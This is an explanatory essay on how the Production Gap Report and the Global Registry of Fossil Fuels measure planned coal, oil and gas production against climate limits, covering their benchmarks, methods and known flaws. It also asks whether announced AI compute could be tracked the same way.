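# Tracking planned fossil fuel production against climate limits, and whether planned AI compute could be tracked the same way

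## Why campaigners count planned supply

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold global warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Meeting either goal means burning much less coal, oil and gas, yet the agreement does not mention fossil fuels. It also gives nobody the task of checking whether governments' planned production fits these goals, so research institutes and campaign groups have taken it up. They add up the coal, oil and gas that governments intend to extract and compare the total with what a temperature goal allows. The best-known comparison, the Production Gap Report (2025), put planned production in 2030 at 120% above the level consistent with 1.5°C.

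Companies often announce data centers for building and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems well before the centers open, and some people want governments to cap this expansion. Governments have not agreed on a cap, so nobody can yet calculate how far the announced capacity exceeds one. Whether such a comparison could work for AI depends partly on what made it work for fossil fuels.

### How extraction dropped out of the accounts

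Governments negotiate on climate under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), at yearly conferences known as COPs. Each country reports the emissions produced within its own borders, which is called territorial accounting. When a Japanese power station burns Australian coal, the carbon dioxide counts as Japan's emissions. For that coal, Australia reports only what its own mines, processing plants and railways emit. A discussion brief from the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) notes that this is usually a small amount. A large exporter can therefore extract far more fuel while its reported emissions barely change.

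Extraction-based emissions assign the carbon dioxide from producing and burning a fuel to the country that extracted it, wherever it is burned. SEI's *How to address fossil fuel production under the UNFCCC* (2017) puts Australia's territorial emissions for 2014 at 374 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and its extraction-based emissions at 1,294 million. If Australia then opened mines that exported all their coal, and foreign power stations released another 100 million tonnes a year by burning it, Australia's extraction-based emissions would rise to 1,394 million tonnes while its territorial emissions would hardly change.

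The opposite is true for importers. India had 2,020 million tonnes on the territorial account and 1,228 million on the extraction-based one, so switching entirely to extraction-based accounting would understate India's coal burning. Adding the two accounts together would count exported tonnes twice. Resilience's *Five Ways the Paris Agreement can Address Oversupply of Fossil Fuels* therefore recommends extraction-based accounting as a complement to territorial accounting rather than as a replacement.

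Observers give different reasons why extraction was left out for so long. The World Economic Forum's *Energy Transition* (2015) defends territorial accounting partly on the ground that the data exist. SEI cites a wish to treat all sources of greenhouse gases alike and to accommodate the big producers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *To Tackle Climate Change, Keep Fossil Fuels in the Ground* says that governments, encouraged by industry lobbyists, chose to work on demand and leave supply alone.

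Data may well explain the original design, but they explain much less about recent talks. Nearly 200 countries first agreed to transition away from fossil fuels at COP28 in 2023, and they set no binding timetable, as the journalist Steven Grattan reports in *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia*. In November 2026, COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, ended without an overall agreement. According to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a small group of countries blocked any language on fossil fuels, and a larger group refused a text that omitted them. The dispute was about whether governments would commit to producing and using less, and settling it did not require better statistics.

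### Why plans matter before anyone burns the fuel

Supply-side policies, such as Costa Rica's moratorium on oil exploration, limit the production of something harmful, while demand-side policies, such as a carbon price on power stations, limit its use. *The case for a supply-side climate treaty* (Asheim et al., 2019) classes the Paris Agreement as a demand-side treaty and notes that regulating either side could be enough if the rules covered all production or all consumption. A skeptic can argue from this that there is no need to count supply, because a proper cap on emissions would keep the fuel that nobody may burn in the ground.

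However, the caps have gaps, and oil fields last a long time. A hypothetical field might need $50 a barrel to cover its construction and running costs, $20 of which is running costs. If the forecast price is $40 before construction, the project doesn't go ahead. Once the field is built, the construction money is already spent, and a barrel sold at $40 still earns $20 more than it costs to pump, so the field keeps producing. A climate policy strong enough to prevent the field from being built can therefore be too weak to close it later, which is known as lock-in. Jobs, tax receipts and pipelines reinforce lock-in because they give people reasons to defend the field.

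Plans also indicate political commitment better than climate pledges do. Climate Home News' *Countries must address this major Paris Agreement blind spot* reports SEI research which found that a third of fossil-fuel-producing countries did not mention extraction in their national climate pledges, so those pledges would not have revealed new coal mines. Plans can change quickly, though, and a two-year-old count of planned supply may reflect a policy that no longer exists. Under President Gustavo Petro, Colombia stopped awarding oil and gas exploration contracts and in April 2026 helped launch a coalition of countries to transition away from fossil fuels. His successor took office in August promising to revive exploration, and by November, Grattan reports, Colombia had left the coalition.

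A more serious objection to supply-side policy is that one country's restraint may raise the price and increase production elsewhere. SEI partly concedes this when it says that limits work best if nations adopt them together. The objection weakens the case for isolated bans more than the case for counting, because if production can move between countries, only a global total can show whether it has fallen.

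That total should stay below the carbon budget, which is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a given chance of staying below a temperature limit. Requiring a higher chance makes the budget smaller. A budget can be calculated because warming rises roughly in proportion to accumulated emissions. The United Nations' Emissions Gap Report for 2026 estimates that five years of emissions at current levels, about 200 billion tonnes, add around 0.1°C to peak warming, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

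The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes and this year's emissions at 43.3 billion. At that rate, the budget would last about three and a half years. Many planned mines would not have opened by then. The campaign group Oil Change International estimates in *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026) that existing extraction projects alone would emit nearly seven times the remaining budget. Even if the true figure were half that, existing projects would exhaust the budget several times over without any new ones.

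The same Emissions Gap Report concludes that warming will inevitably exceed 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C. In its lowest scenario, warming peaks at about 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century, and returning to 1.5°C requires removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. A benchmark must therefore now specify how much overshoot it allows and for how long. Planned supply still matters, because every additional tonne of carbon dioxide emitted raises the peak or adds to the amount people must later remove.

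The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty initiative, one campaign that wants supply figures, seeks a binding agreement to end the expansion of coal, oil and gas, phase out existing production and help pay for the change. Thirty countries are now developing such a treaty, according to the initiative's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*. In its 2021 briefing, *A Global Registry of Fossil Fuels*, the initiative complained that the public had no comprehensive, government-verified source on what is in the ground and what producers extract.

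### What compute is

Compute is the capacity of specialized chips to perform the calculations that train and run AI models. A chatbot's model consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the chips pass text through the model in small pieces called tokens, compare its predictions with the token that comes next, and adjust the parameters slightly. They repeat this a huge number of times. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, and each of these steps is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

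Training a model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of text, by a common rule of thumb. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at a numerical precision common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that practical rate, one H100 would take about 475 years to finish the run, and ten thousand working together would take about 17 days.

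Training runs are measured in FLOP, an amount comparable to barrels of oil, while chips are measured in FLOP per second, a rate comparable to barrels per day. Because newer chips are faster and several companies make their own designs, analysts often express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its computing performance. For example, 1,000 chips that are each 2.5 times as fast as an H100 count as 2,500 H100-equivalents. The conversion is approximate because it ignores differences in memory and in the connections between chips, and because the ratio depends on the numerical precision the analyst chooses.

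The chips sit in data centers, large buildings with heavy cooling equipment, and outsiders can roughly estimate how much compute a data center holds from its power supply. The same buildings also handle inference, the running of a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, or 200 billion FLOP per token for the model above, a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. After 30 trillion tokens, though, inference has used as much compute as training did, and a popular service will go on to process more. Many chips can do either job, so outsiders cannot tell from the size of a planned data center how much of it the owner will use to train new models.

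### Why some people want to limit the hardware

Some people who want to restrict AI live near a proposed data center and object to its demand for electricity and water. Others fear that more capable systems will escape human control or help someone build weapons. Hardware appeals to this second group largely for practical reasons. A trained model is a file, so anyone who obtains it can easily copy it and keep it on a few disks, but somebody has to manufacture chips, ship them, house them and supply them with power.

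Few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs a large share of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that the leading factories depend on. A rule on chips would therefore apply to only a few companies, and inspectors could count the chips. Large data centers, like mines, take long enough to build that a government could intervene before they operate.

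The parallel with fuel is weaker for harm, because the harm from compute depends on what it is used for. A tonne of a given coal releases about the same carbon dioxide whoever burns it, but the same chips can train a weather model or a system for breaking into computers. Developers also keep finding ways to build equally capable systems with less compute, so a cap that restricts what they can build today may not do so in a few years. Supporters of hardware limits answer that the most capable systems have generally needed the most compute. If that holds, compute is a rough proxy for danger, which may be enough for a cap that regulators revise often but is a much weaker basis for a fixed budget like the one for carbon.

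### What any gap measure needs

Anyone comparing planned production with a limit needs a record of plans, a common unit, the limit itself, and an audience able to act.

The record has to cover planned production early enough for someone to change it. It also has to separate firm projects from aspirations, or the total will include mines and data centers that nobody builds. Much of the information on fossil fuels is in national plans, official outlooks and state company documents, while private companies hold most of the information on compute.

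Coal is measured in tonnes, oil in barrels and gas in cubic meters, so analysts add them up by converting each to the carbon dioxide it releases. They can also add up different chips in H100-equivalents and training runs in FLOP, but neither unit converts into an amount of harm.

Planned fossil fuel production has to be compared with a limit that comes from outside the plans. Climate science shows how emissions affect warming, and governments chose how much warming to accept. A compute gap would be planned compute minus the amount a stated limit would allow, but there is no agreed limit for compute. An analyst can still publish the total without one, but readers can't judge from the total alone whether it is too high.

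Finally, someone who reads the result must have the power to change the plans. The delegates in Antalya had known for years that planned production exceeded the climate limits, but a small group could block a response because decisions required consensus. Licensing ministries, lenders, courts and local planning authorities have narrower powers, but each can delay or stop a particular project without waiting for other countries to agree.

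## The Production Gap Report

The Stockholm Environment Institute and several partners, including the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), published the first Production Gap Report in 2019. According to IISD's *Governments’ Fossil Fuel Production Plans Continue to Steer World Further From Paris* (2025), they modeled it on the United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) Emissions Gap Report and meant the two to complement each other. The institutes usually state the production gap as the percentage by which planned 2030 production exceeds the amount a temperature limit allows, so a gap of 100% means that planned production is twice that amount.

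Further editions came out in 2020, 2021, 2023 and September 2025. UNEP was a co-publisher through 2023, alongside SEI, IISD, the research institute Climate Analytics and the think tank E3G. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *About This Report* (2025) lists only SEI, Climate Analytics and IISD in its citation for the 2025 edition, and the press release doesn't explain UNEP's absence. This fifth edition still appears to be the latest. The institutes have published every two years since 2021, so the next would come out in 2027 if they keep that schedule.

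### Adding up national plans

The calculation compares an estimate of what the world plans to produce, called the government plans and projections pathway, with a benchmark. Governments have no standard form for reporting future production, and many don't report it regularly, so the researchers search for documents country by country. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Online Appendix to the 2023 Production Gap Report* (2023) lists the documents they used. The 2025 edition of the report uses the same method with plans available in August 2025.

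Some governments publish roughly what the researchers need. The British regulator, for example, projects North Sea oil and gas output for every year to 2050. For other countries, the researchers had to estimate. They assumed that oil output in the United Arab Emirates would grow in line with the capacity target of the state company ADNOC. Mexico had not updated its 2018 outlook, and its production had already diverged from it, so the researchers applied the outlook's growth rates to actual production in 2021. China publishes no official production projections, so they used outlooks from the research institutes of two state oil companies, CNPC and Sinopec. These outlooks give coal consumption instead of production, so the researchers calculated production from consumption and expected imports.

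The 2023 edition profiled 20 countries, and the researchers found usable projections for all except South Africa. Inside Climate News' *Top Fossil Fuel Producing Nations Plan to Blow Past Climate Targets* reports that the institutes chose countries for their production levels, available data and clear climate targets. The 19 countries with projections produced about 80% of the world's fossil fuels in 2021, measured by energy content. The nine countries with coal projections account for 93% of coal output, while those with oil and gas projections account for 74% of oil output and 72% of gas output.

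The researchers then convert every figure to exajoules (EJ). One exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, roughly the energy in 45 million tonnes of average coal. They use a separate conversion factor for each country because fuel quality varies. A million tonnes of Australian coal counts as 0.025 EJ, and the same weight of Indian coal as 0.015 EJ. They also exclude gas that never reaches a customer. For Brazil, they subtract 52% from the production figures because these include gas that operators pump back underground, burn off or use themselves.

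Many documents give figures only for every fifth year, and the researchers fill in the years between with a straight line. If a country plans 10 EJ in 2025 and 12 EJ in 2030, they enter 10.8 EJ for 2027.

The documents also stop at different dates. To extend a short projection to 2050, the researchers use the Stated Policies Scenario, in which the International Energy Agency (IEA) models where governments' stated policies would lead. They apply the scenario's percentage change for that country and fuel to the last figure in the national document. A projection that ends at 10 EJ in 2035 becomes 9.2 EJ in 2040 if the scenario shows an 8% fall between those years. This mostly affects later decades, but some 2030 figures also depend on it, because Australia's oil projection ended in 2028 and ADNOC's target was for 2027.

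The report also uses the IEA scenario to scale up from 19 countries to the whole world. In that scenario, the countries with oil projections produce 76% of the world's oil in 2030. If those countries together plan 152 EJ, the global estimate is 152 ÷ 0.76, or 200 EJ. The share is 91% for coal and 74% for gas. About a quarter of the oil and gas in the global total therefore comes from assumed market shares rather than government documents.

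### Choosing the benchmark

The benchmark pathway comes from scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, compiled for its 2022 assessment. Research teams produce the scenarios with computer models that look for the cheapest changes in energy and land use that would meet a climate goal. Each scenario includes the amounts of coal, oil and gas the world uses over time.

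The IPCC's database holds 97 scenarios with a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C in 2100, with little or no overshoot. Another 310 have a more than two-thirds chance of keeping peak warming below 2°C. SEI and its partners do not use all of them, because many allow the world to burn more fuel now and remove the carbon dioxide later. Some of the removal comes from planting forests. More of it may come from growing crops, burning them for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground, a method called bioenergy with carbon capture and storage. Both methods need a lot of land, so they could compete with food production and wildlife.

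The researchers therefore discard any scenario that, on average between 2040 and 2060, removes more than 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year through bioenergy or more than 3.6 billion through forests. They limit total carbon capture and storage to 8.6 billion tonnes a year, since most models don't include practical limits on how fast companies can inject carbon dioxide underground. They also exclude scenarios in which governments delay serious action until after 2030 and scenarios not on track for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2100. This leaves 36 of the 97 scenarios for 1.5°C and 64 of the 310 for 2°C.

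For each fuel and year, the benchmark is the median of the remaining scenarios. For example, coal use in 2030 is above the benchmark in half of them and below it in the other half.

To combine the three fuels, the Production Gap Report converts the energy in each into extraction-based emissions, measured in billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (GtCO2eq). This unit weights methane and other greenhouse gases by how much they warm the planet. The 2023 conversion factors are 0.098 GtCO2eq per exajoule of coal, 0.069 for oil and 0.058 for gas.

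### A worked example

Suppose the world plans to produce 170 EJ of coal, 200 EJ of oil and 170 EJ of gas in 2030. These are round numbers for illustration, but the percentage gaps and emission factors below come from the 2023 edition. A coal gap of 460% means planned coal is 5.6 times the benchmark, so the benchmark is 170 ÷ 5.6, or 30.4 EJ. Multiplying both amounts by coal's emission factor, 0.098 Gt per EJ, gives 16.7 Gt for the plans and 3.0 Gt for the benchmark.

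| Fuel | Planned (EJ) | Gap | Benchmark (EJ) | Planned emissions (GtCO2eq) | Benchmark emissions (GtCO2eq) | Difference (GtCO2eq) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 170 | 460% | 30.4 | 16.7 | 3.0 | 13.7 |
| Oil | 200 | 29% | 155.0 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 3.1 |
| Gas | 170 | 82% | 93.4 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Total | 540 | | 278.8 | 40.3 | 19.1 | 21.2 |

The total gap is 21.2 ÷ 19.1, or about 111%, close to the 110% that the institutes published in 2023. Coal makes up less than a third of the planned energy but nearly two thirds of the gap. If the researchers compared exajoules instead of emissions, the gap in this example would be 94%, because coal, which releases more greenhouse gas per unit of energy, would count for less.

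The Stockholm Environment Institute acknowledges that the emission factors may drift as the types of coal and oil change, but argues that this doesn't affect the gap because the same factors apply to the plans and to the benchmark. That is strictly true only if all three factors are wrong by the same proportion, because their relative sizes determine how much weight coal gets in the total. The 2021 edition used lower factors that covered only the carbon dioxide from burning the fuel (0.091, 0.061 and 0.052), and with those the example gives a gap of 114%. The difference is small, but about a third as large as the rise in the gap between the 2023 and 2025 editions.

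### The results from 2019 to 2025

The total for 1.5°C has stayed between 110% and 120% since the series began, while the figures for individual fuels have moved a lot.

| Edition | Total above 1.5°C | Total above 2°C | Coal above 1.5°C | Oil above 1.5°C | Gas above 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 120% (corrected: 110%) | 52% (corrected: 46%) | about 260% (estimate) | about 60% (estimate) | about 70% (estimate) |
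| 2021 | 110% | 45% | 240% | 57% | 71% |
| 2023 | 110% | 69% | 460% | 29% | 82% |
| 2025 | 120% | 77% | 500% | 31% | 92% |

The 2021 figures are from IISD's *The Production Gap* (2021), and most of the 2025 figures are from the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI)'s *2025 Report* (2025). The 2019 estimates for single fuels are calculated backward from the 2021 figures, using the corrected coal figures and the changes in planned production between the two editions. The table leaves out the 2020 edition because SEI compares 2021 directly with 2019.

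The 2019 correction was needed because the researchers had misread a unit in an Indian government table. The table gave coal production in "million tonnes of coal equivalent", which normally means a fixed amount of energy. The researchers later concluded from other sources that it meant tonnes of typical Indian coal, which contains much less energy. The appendix to the Stockholm Environment Institute's *The Production Gap* (2021) explains that the correction lowers planned coal for 2030 by 7% and the total gap from 120% to 110%. It also states that planned production of all fuels together falls by 11%, but that cannot be right if only coal changed, and the corrected gaps imply a fall of about 4%. The correction changed the headline gap by as much as six years of changes in government plans later did.

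Between 2019 and 2021, the researchers kept the same benchmark and expanded the sample from eight countries to 15. Planned production for 2030 changed by only 0.5% from the corrected figure. Part of the change in oil came from the IEA's estimates rather than the sampled governments' plans. The IEA had raised its estimate of the share of future oil that the sampled countries would supply, which reduced the amount added for other countries. For example, if the sampled countries plan to produce 140 EJ, the estimated world total is 200 EJ at a 70% share but 192 EJ at 73%. SEI treated the gap as largely unchanged, which was sensible because much of the difference came from changes in method.

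The 2023 edition is much harder to compare with its predecessor. The researchers added four countries, switched to the newer IPCC scenarios, introduced the filters for total carbon capture, delayed action and net-zero emissions, and began to count emissions from production as well as combustion. The coal gap nearly doubled, from 240% to 460%. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute, almost half of the added difference between planned coal production and the benchmark came from higher projections, mainly in China, and the rest came from scenarios that phase out coal faster.

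Most of the jump in the percentage gap came from dividing by a smaller benchmark, so a reader who saw only the two published figures could wrongly conclude that governments had planned far more coal than before. If higher plans and the lower benchmark each contributed about half of the extra exajoules, planned coal rose by roughly 10% and the benchmark fell by about a third. The higher plans alone would have raised the gap from 240% to around 270%, while the lower benchmark alone would have raised it to just over 400%.

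The new scenarios had the opposite effect for oil, allowing a slightly slower decline. This is the main reason the oil gap fell from 57% to 29%. The gas gap widened mainly because the new benchmark fell faster. These changes largely canceled out in the 1.5°C total, but not in the 2°C total, where the gap rose from 45% to 69%. SEI notes that excluding scenarios with delayed action particularly affects the 2°C benchmark, which makes sense because those scenarios keep fossil fuel use high until 2030. A 10% increase in planned coal alone would have raised the 2°C gap only to about 50%.

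The rise from 2023 to 2025 is easier to interpret because the institutes kept the same method. Climate & Capitalism's *1.5º out of reach* (2025), which reprints much of the executive summary, reports that planned production for 2030 had risen in two years by 7% for coal and 5% for gas. Applying only those two increases to the worked example raises the gap from 111% to 120%, so higher planned production can account for the whole rise.

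Much of it comes from China. Derik Broekhoff of SEI, a coordinating lead author, told reporters that China mines over half of the world's coal and now plans to reduce production more slowly through 2030 than it had planned in the previous edition, according to WBHM's *Leaders promised to cut climate pollution, then doubled down on fossil fuels* (2025). *The Gap Between Climate Targets and Fossil Fuel Production Is Wider Than Ever* (Drugmand, 2025) reports that projections for the United States also rose, by 9% for oil and 12% for gas. Russia projects 20% more coal by 2030 and 25% more gas than in 2024.

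Of the 20 countries in the 2025 edition, 17 plan to produce more of at least one fuel in 2030, and 11 expect to produce more of at least one fuel than they expected in 2023. But six are developing scenarios for domestic production that fit national or global net-zero targets, up from four, and Germany now expects to phase out coal faster than it did in earlier years.

### Misreadings of the headline

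The publishers have stated the main result inconsistently. On the Climate Analytics page, *Production Gap Report 2025* (Broekhoff, Grant and colleagues, 2025) correctly gives planned fossil fuel production as exceeding the level consistent with 1.5°C "by more than 120%". On SEI's web page, *The Production Gap Report 2025* (Broekhoff, Ghosh and Burton, 2025) gives it as "120% the volume" consistent with 1.5°C, though a caption on the same page gives around 120% more. If the 1.5°C level is 100, planned production is 220, not the 120 that "120% the volume" implies. Anyone who takes that wording literally will think that planned production needs to fall by a sixth, when it needs to fall by more than half.

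Another common mistake is to attribute the gap to the sampled countries. Schonhardt (2025) writes in *World leaders pledged to cut fossil fuel production. They’re doing the opposite* that the top 19 producers plan to extract fuel at a rate 120% above the 1.5°C level. That percentage compares estimated world production with a world benchmark. Comparing only the 19 countries' production with that benchmark would give a smaller gap, and nobody has worked out a benchmark for those countries alone.

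### Many of the plans are forecasts

Some of the figures behind the phrase "governments plan to produce" are estimates or company scenarios rather than amounts that officials have decided on. In the United States, private companies make most decisions about drilling. The US figures come from the "reference" case of the Energy Information Administration, a federal statistics agency, which estimates future production without setting a goal. For Saudi oil, the report averages two scenarios from a prospectus that the state oil company, Aramco, wrote for investors. Demand levels off in one, and the transition away from oil is faster in the other. For China, the report relies on research institutes that belong to state companies.

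The Stockholm Environment Institute acknowledges this in the 2021 appendix, explaining that it writes "plans and projections" because the documents differ in detail, certainty and intent. It defends the Chinese sources by saying that both institutes behind them are deeply involved in the country's energy research and policymaking. Even a forecast that isn't a government decision is useful evidence about policy. Governments award licenses, set taxes and pay subsidies, and a projection under current policy shows roughly how much a country will extract if its government changes none of these. This argument works well where the state owns the producer, but less well for the United States, where a new assumption about oil prices could raise the projection without any government action.

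In the 2025 edition, one of the largest recent changes in a producer's policy had no effect on the reported gap. President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising to expand fossil fuel production, but the US figures come from an outlook that, as Drugmand notes, does not account for his administration's announced plans. Neil Grant of Climate Analytics, a co-author of the report, said the gap would grow if the administration carried out its promises.

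Adding forecasts together also mixes different levels of ambition. For Canada, the researchers used a scenario in which the country reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, because that target is in Canadian law. For Indonesia, they used business as usual. The 2021 edition used a different scenario for Canada, which explains part of the fall in planned gas for 2040 between the two editions. A government can therefore reduce its apparent contribution by publishing a more optimistic forecast, even if it cancels no wells.

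National projections may also be impossible to achieve all at once. Together they exceed the production that the IEA expects under governments' stated policies. Several exporters can each expect to sell more gas, but they can't all be right if their customers buy less than they assume. The estimate is therefore likely to overstate how much the world will extract in 2030. But SEI and its partners are measuring the mismatch between governments' production plans and their climate goals, which can do damage even if some of the fuel is never sold. Companies will already have built the mines and wells, and lock-in will make them hard to close.

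### The scenarios affect the size of the gap

The jump in the coal gap in 2023 shows how sensitive the results are to the benchmark. In the worked example, raising the coal benchmark from 30 to 61 EJ reduces the coal gap from 460% to 180%. The total gap also falls substantially, from 111% to 83%, but planned production remains far above the limit.

The scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures, so taking their median is not a neutral choice. Research teams can submit as many as they like, and a team that submits many variants has more influence on the median. Of the 36 scenarios that the researchers kept for 1.5°C in 2023, 16 come from one family of models, REMIND, and 11 from another, MESSAGE. Judging by their names, five of the MESSAGE scenarios are variants of the same scenario. The 2021 benchmark used 19 scenarios for 1.5°C. None came from REMIND, and seven came from POLES,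 a model that supplied only one in 2023. Some of the change in the benchmark may therefore be due to which teams contributed scenarios.

Because the models minimize cost, their results also depend on which fuel is cheapest to cut first. The newer scenarios allow slightly more oil and compensate by phasing out coal much faster. Other scenarios could reach the same temperature with more coal and a steeper fall in oil. The 500% figure for coal therefore depends on how much oil and gas the scenarios allow, and is not a physical limit on coal alone. This has political consequences, because a benchmark that cuts coal first places a heavier burden on China and India than on the Gulf states.

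A critic could argue that the filters are too strict and make the gap look bigger, or that they are too loose, since only three of the 36 scenarios for 1.5°C keep total carbon removal within what a group of experts considered feasible. SEI and its partners publish the filters and a full list of the scenarios, so anyone can repeat the calculation with different filters.

The gap also appears under quite different benchmarks. Against the 2°C benchmark, which most governments would consider a minimum, the 2025 gap is 77%, with coal 330% too high, oil 16% and gas 33%. The institutes also compare plans with the fossil fuel production implied by countries' climate pledges, which requires no choice of temperature limit. The Stockholm Environment Institute finds planned production 35% above that level in 2030 and 141% above it in 2050. The exact percentage is debatable, but no reasonable choice of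 scenario seems likely to eliminate the gap.

The 1.5°C benchmark is outdated. Its scenarios assume that fossil fuel production would peak and start falling in the early 2020s, but production kept growing. According to Climate & Capitalism, the institutes expect production in 2030 to exceed the 1.5°C level even if governments begin rapid cuts immediately. They also say that reaching the 2030 benchmark would no longer be enough, because the world would already have extracted more over the decade than the scenarios allow. Comparing production in 2030 alone misses this excess. If two countries each produced 10 EJ that year, one after years of decline and the other after a sudden cut, the comparison would show no difference between them, even though the second had emitted far more by then.

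### A global pathway gives no country a share

The benchmark sets a limit for world production but doesn't divide it among countries. Norway can argue that its oil is relatively clean to extract, Nigeria can argue that it needs the income, and the United States can argue that its gas replaces coal elsewhere. Each can accept that the world plans to produce too much fossil fuel and still argue that other countries should make the cuts.

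Dividing the benchmark in proportion to current plans would be simple, but it would reward countries for planning to expand. With an oil gap of 29%, every country would have to produce about 22% less than it plans. Suppose one country now produces 2 EJ and plans to double its output by 2030, while another produces 4 EJ and plans no change. Both could produce 3.1 EJ in 2030, so the first could increase production by more than half while the second would have to cut its production by about 22%. Governments would also have a reason to inflate their plans before anyone set the shares.

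Any fairer rule has to account for a country's wealth, its past extraction, its dependence on fuel revenue and its cost of production. These considerations conflict, and how much each one should count can't be determined from climate scenarios. The institutes have given only global guidance. In 2023 they advised a near-total phase-out of coal by 2040 and a cut of at least three quarters in combined oil and gas production by 2050, compared with 2020. They have good reason not to propose a formula for national shares, since it would probably turn every discussion of the gap into a dispute about the formula.

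The Production Gap Report also profiles 20 countries individually, comparing each government's production plans with its own climate promises. Most of these countries plan production at levels inconsistent with their net-zero ambitions. The comparison is useful to a campaigner in Canada or Australia because it relies on a commitment the government has already made. But a licensing ministry can't use it to decide which oil field or coal mine to refuse, because that requires data on individual projects.

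## The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels

The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels is a free online database that lists production and reserves of coal, oil and gas by country and, for most of the world's output, by field or mine. It converts each amount into the greenhouse gases that producing and burning the fuel would release. Carbon Tracker, a London think tank that studies how the energy transition affects financial markets, launched it in September 2022 with Global Energy Monitor (GEM), a San Francisco organization that catalogs energy projects. Fortune (2022) reported that until then, detailed data on reserves came mostly from private sellers, and the free data from the IEA focused on demand.

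### From proposal to launch

The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative proposed the registry in September 2020. In a white paper, it asked governments to run the registry themselves, with UNEP, the UNFCCC's secretariat or a new body as host. Each government would fill in a standard table of its reserves, its annual production and any other deposits it had licensed companies to explore. A second table would list what companies based in that country held at home and abroad, so that readers could check one country's report against another's.

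The white paper recommended using developed reserves, the fuel in fields and mines that already operate or are under construction, rather than governments' stated production plans of the kind the Production Gap Report uses. Companies will probably extract this fuel because of lock-in, and the initiative thought governments would find reserve figures harder to manipulate than plans. But developed reserves leave out projects that nobody has started building, which are the cheapest to stop, so the white paper asked for undeveloped reserves as a separate entry.

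Persuading governments would take time, so the initiative invited bids to build a prototype from public sources. Carbon Tracker and GEM won. Both still wanted governments to take over the registry eventually, and Carbon Tracker called on governments to contribute data or verify what the registry already held. The two organizations showed the prototype on November 11, 2021, at a COP26 briefing in Glasgow hosted by Denmark's delegation. Ministers from France, Luxembourg and Sweden welcomed the project in statements printed in Carbon Tracker's *Media Resources*, though none promised any data. Luxembourg's environment minister, Carole Dieschbourg, said it could make a major contribution, "especially if it is adopted by governments".

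The public version opened on September 19, 2022, with an event in New York that included officials from Germany, Tuvalu, Vanuatu and UNEP. By then the registry covered more than 50,000 fields in 89 countries and about 75% of world production, according to the launch edition of Carbon Tracker's *Media Resources*. Lavery's *Open source Global Registry of Fossil Fuels launched* puts coverage of individual projects, measured by emissions, at 93% for coal and 87% for gas, but only 46% for oil.

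### Funding and neutrality

An early FAQ from the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels describes the registry as an initiative of the treaty campaign, which provided the initial funding. The registry's current website doesn't mention this, and its *About Us* page names two foundations as supporters, the New York Community Trust and the Generation Foundation. Carbon Tracker houses the database, and GEM supplies data from its own lists of coal mines and oil and gas fields where no suitable public dataset exists.

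The developers call the registry "policy neutral", which the FAQ defines as taking no position for or against any particular way of managing the energy transition. The people behind it do have views, though. Mark Campanale, who founded Carbon Tracker and chairs the registry's steering committee, is acknowledged in the 2020 white paper as a contributor or reviewer. Around the launch, he urged civil society groups to challenge the licensing of coal, oil and gas projects (quoted in Oneindia's *World's first fossil fuel registry launches*). The press release from the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty Initiative campaign, *Global Registry of Fossil Fuels Can End Secrecy* (2022), called fossil fuels "the weapon of mass destruction of our time".

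The claim of neutrality holds for the choice of policy, such as a carbon tax or a ban on new licenses, but not for the goal, because the developers built the registry to help bring production into line with 1.5°C. This isn't much reason to distrust the numbers, since anyone can look up the source of each one and download the models. It may be more of a problem for the original plan, because a government that opposes limits on production has little reason to give its data to a project that campaigners started.

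### How a barrel becomes CO2-equivalent

A country's page in the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels, such as the *China Country Snapshot*, charts the emissions from ten years of production of each fuel, both from burning it and from its supply chain. It also lists the country's largest projects by emissions. When sources give different figures for the same field, the developers try to keep them all so that users can see the disagreement. Most figures come from governments, and the next most common source is reports that companies file with regulators.

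The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels' *Emissions Methodology* describes how the model converts the weight of oil into energy and then into emissions, using factors from the IPCC. A thousand tonnes of crude oil contains between 40.2 and 44.8 terajoules of energy, and the IPCC's default is 42.3. Burning enough oil to release one terajoule emits between 71.1 and 75.5 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, or 73.3 on average. Multiplying the default energy content by the average emissions gives about 3.1 tonnes of CO2-equivalent for each tonne of crude.

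Some crude becomes plastic, asphalt and other products that nobody burns, so the model deducts 12% for non-fuel use. This leaves emissions of about 2.7 tonnes per tonne of crude, or roughly 370 kilograms per barrel. The 12% is a US figure, which the developers use for every country because they found no public national estimates. The treaty initiative's white paper cites another researcher's figure of 8%, which would raise the estimate of emissions from burning oil by 4% to 5%.

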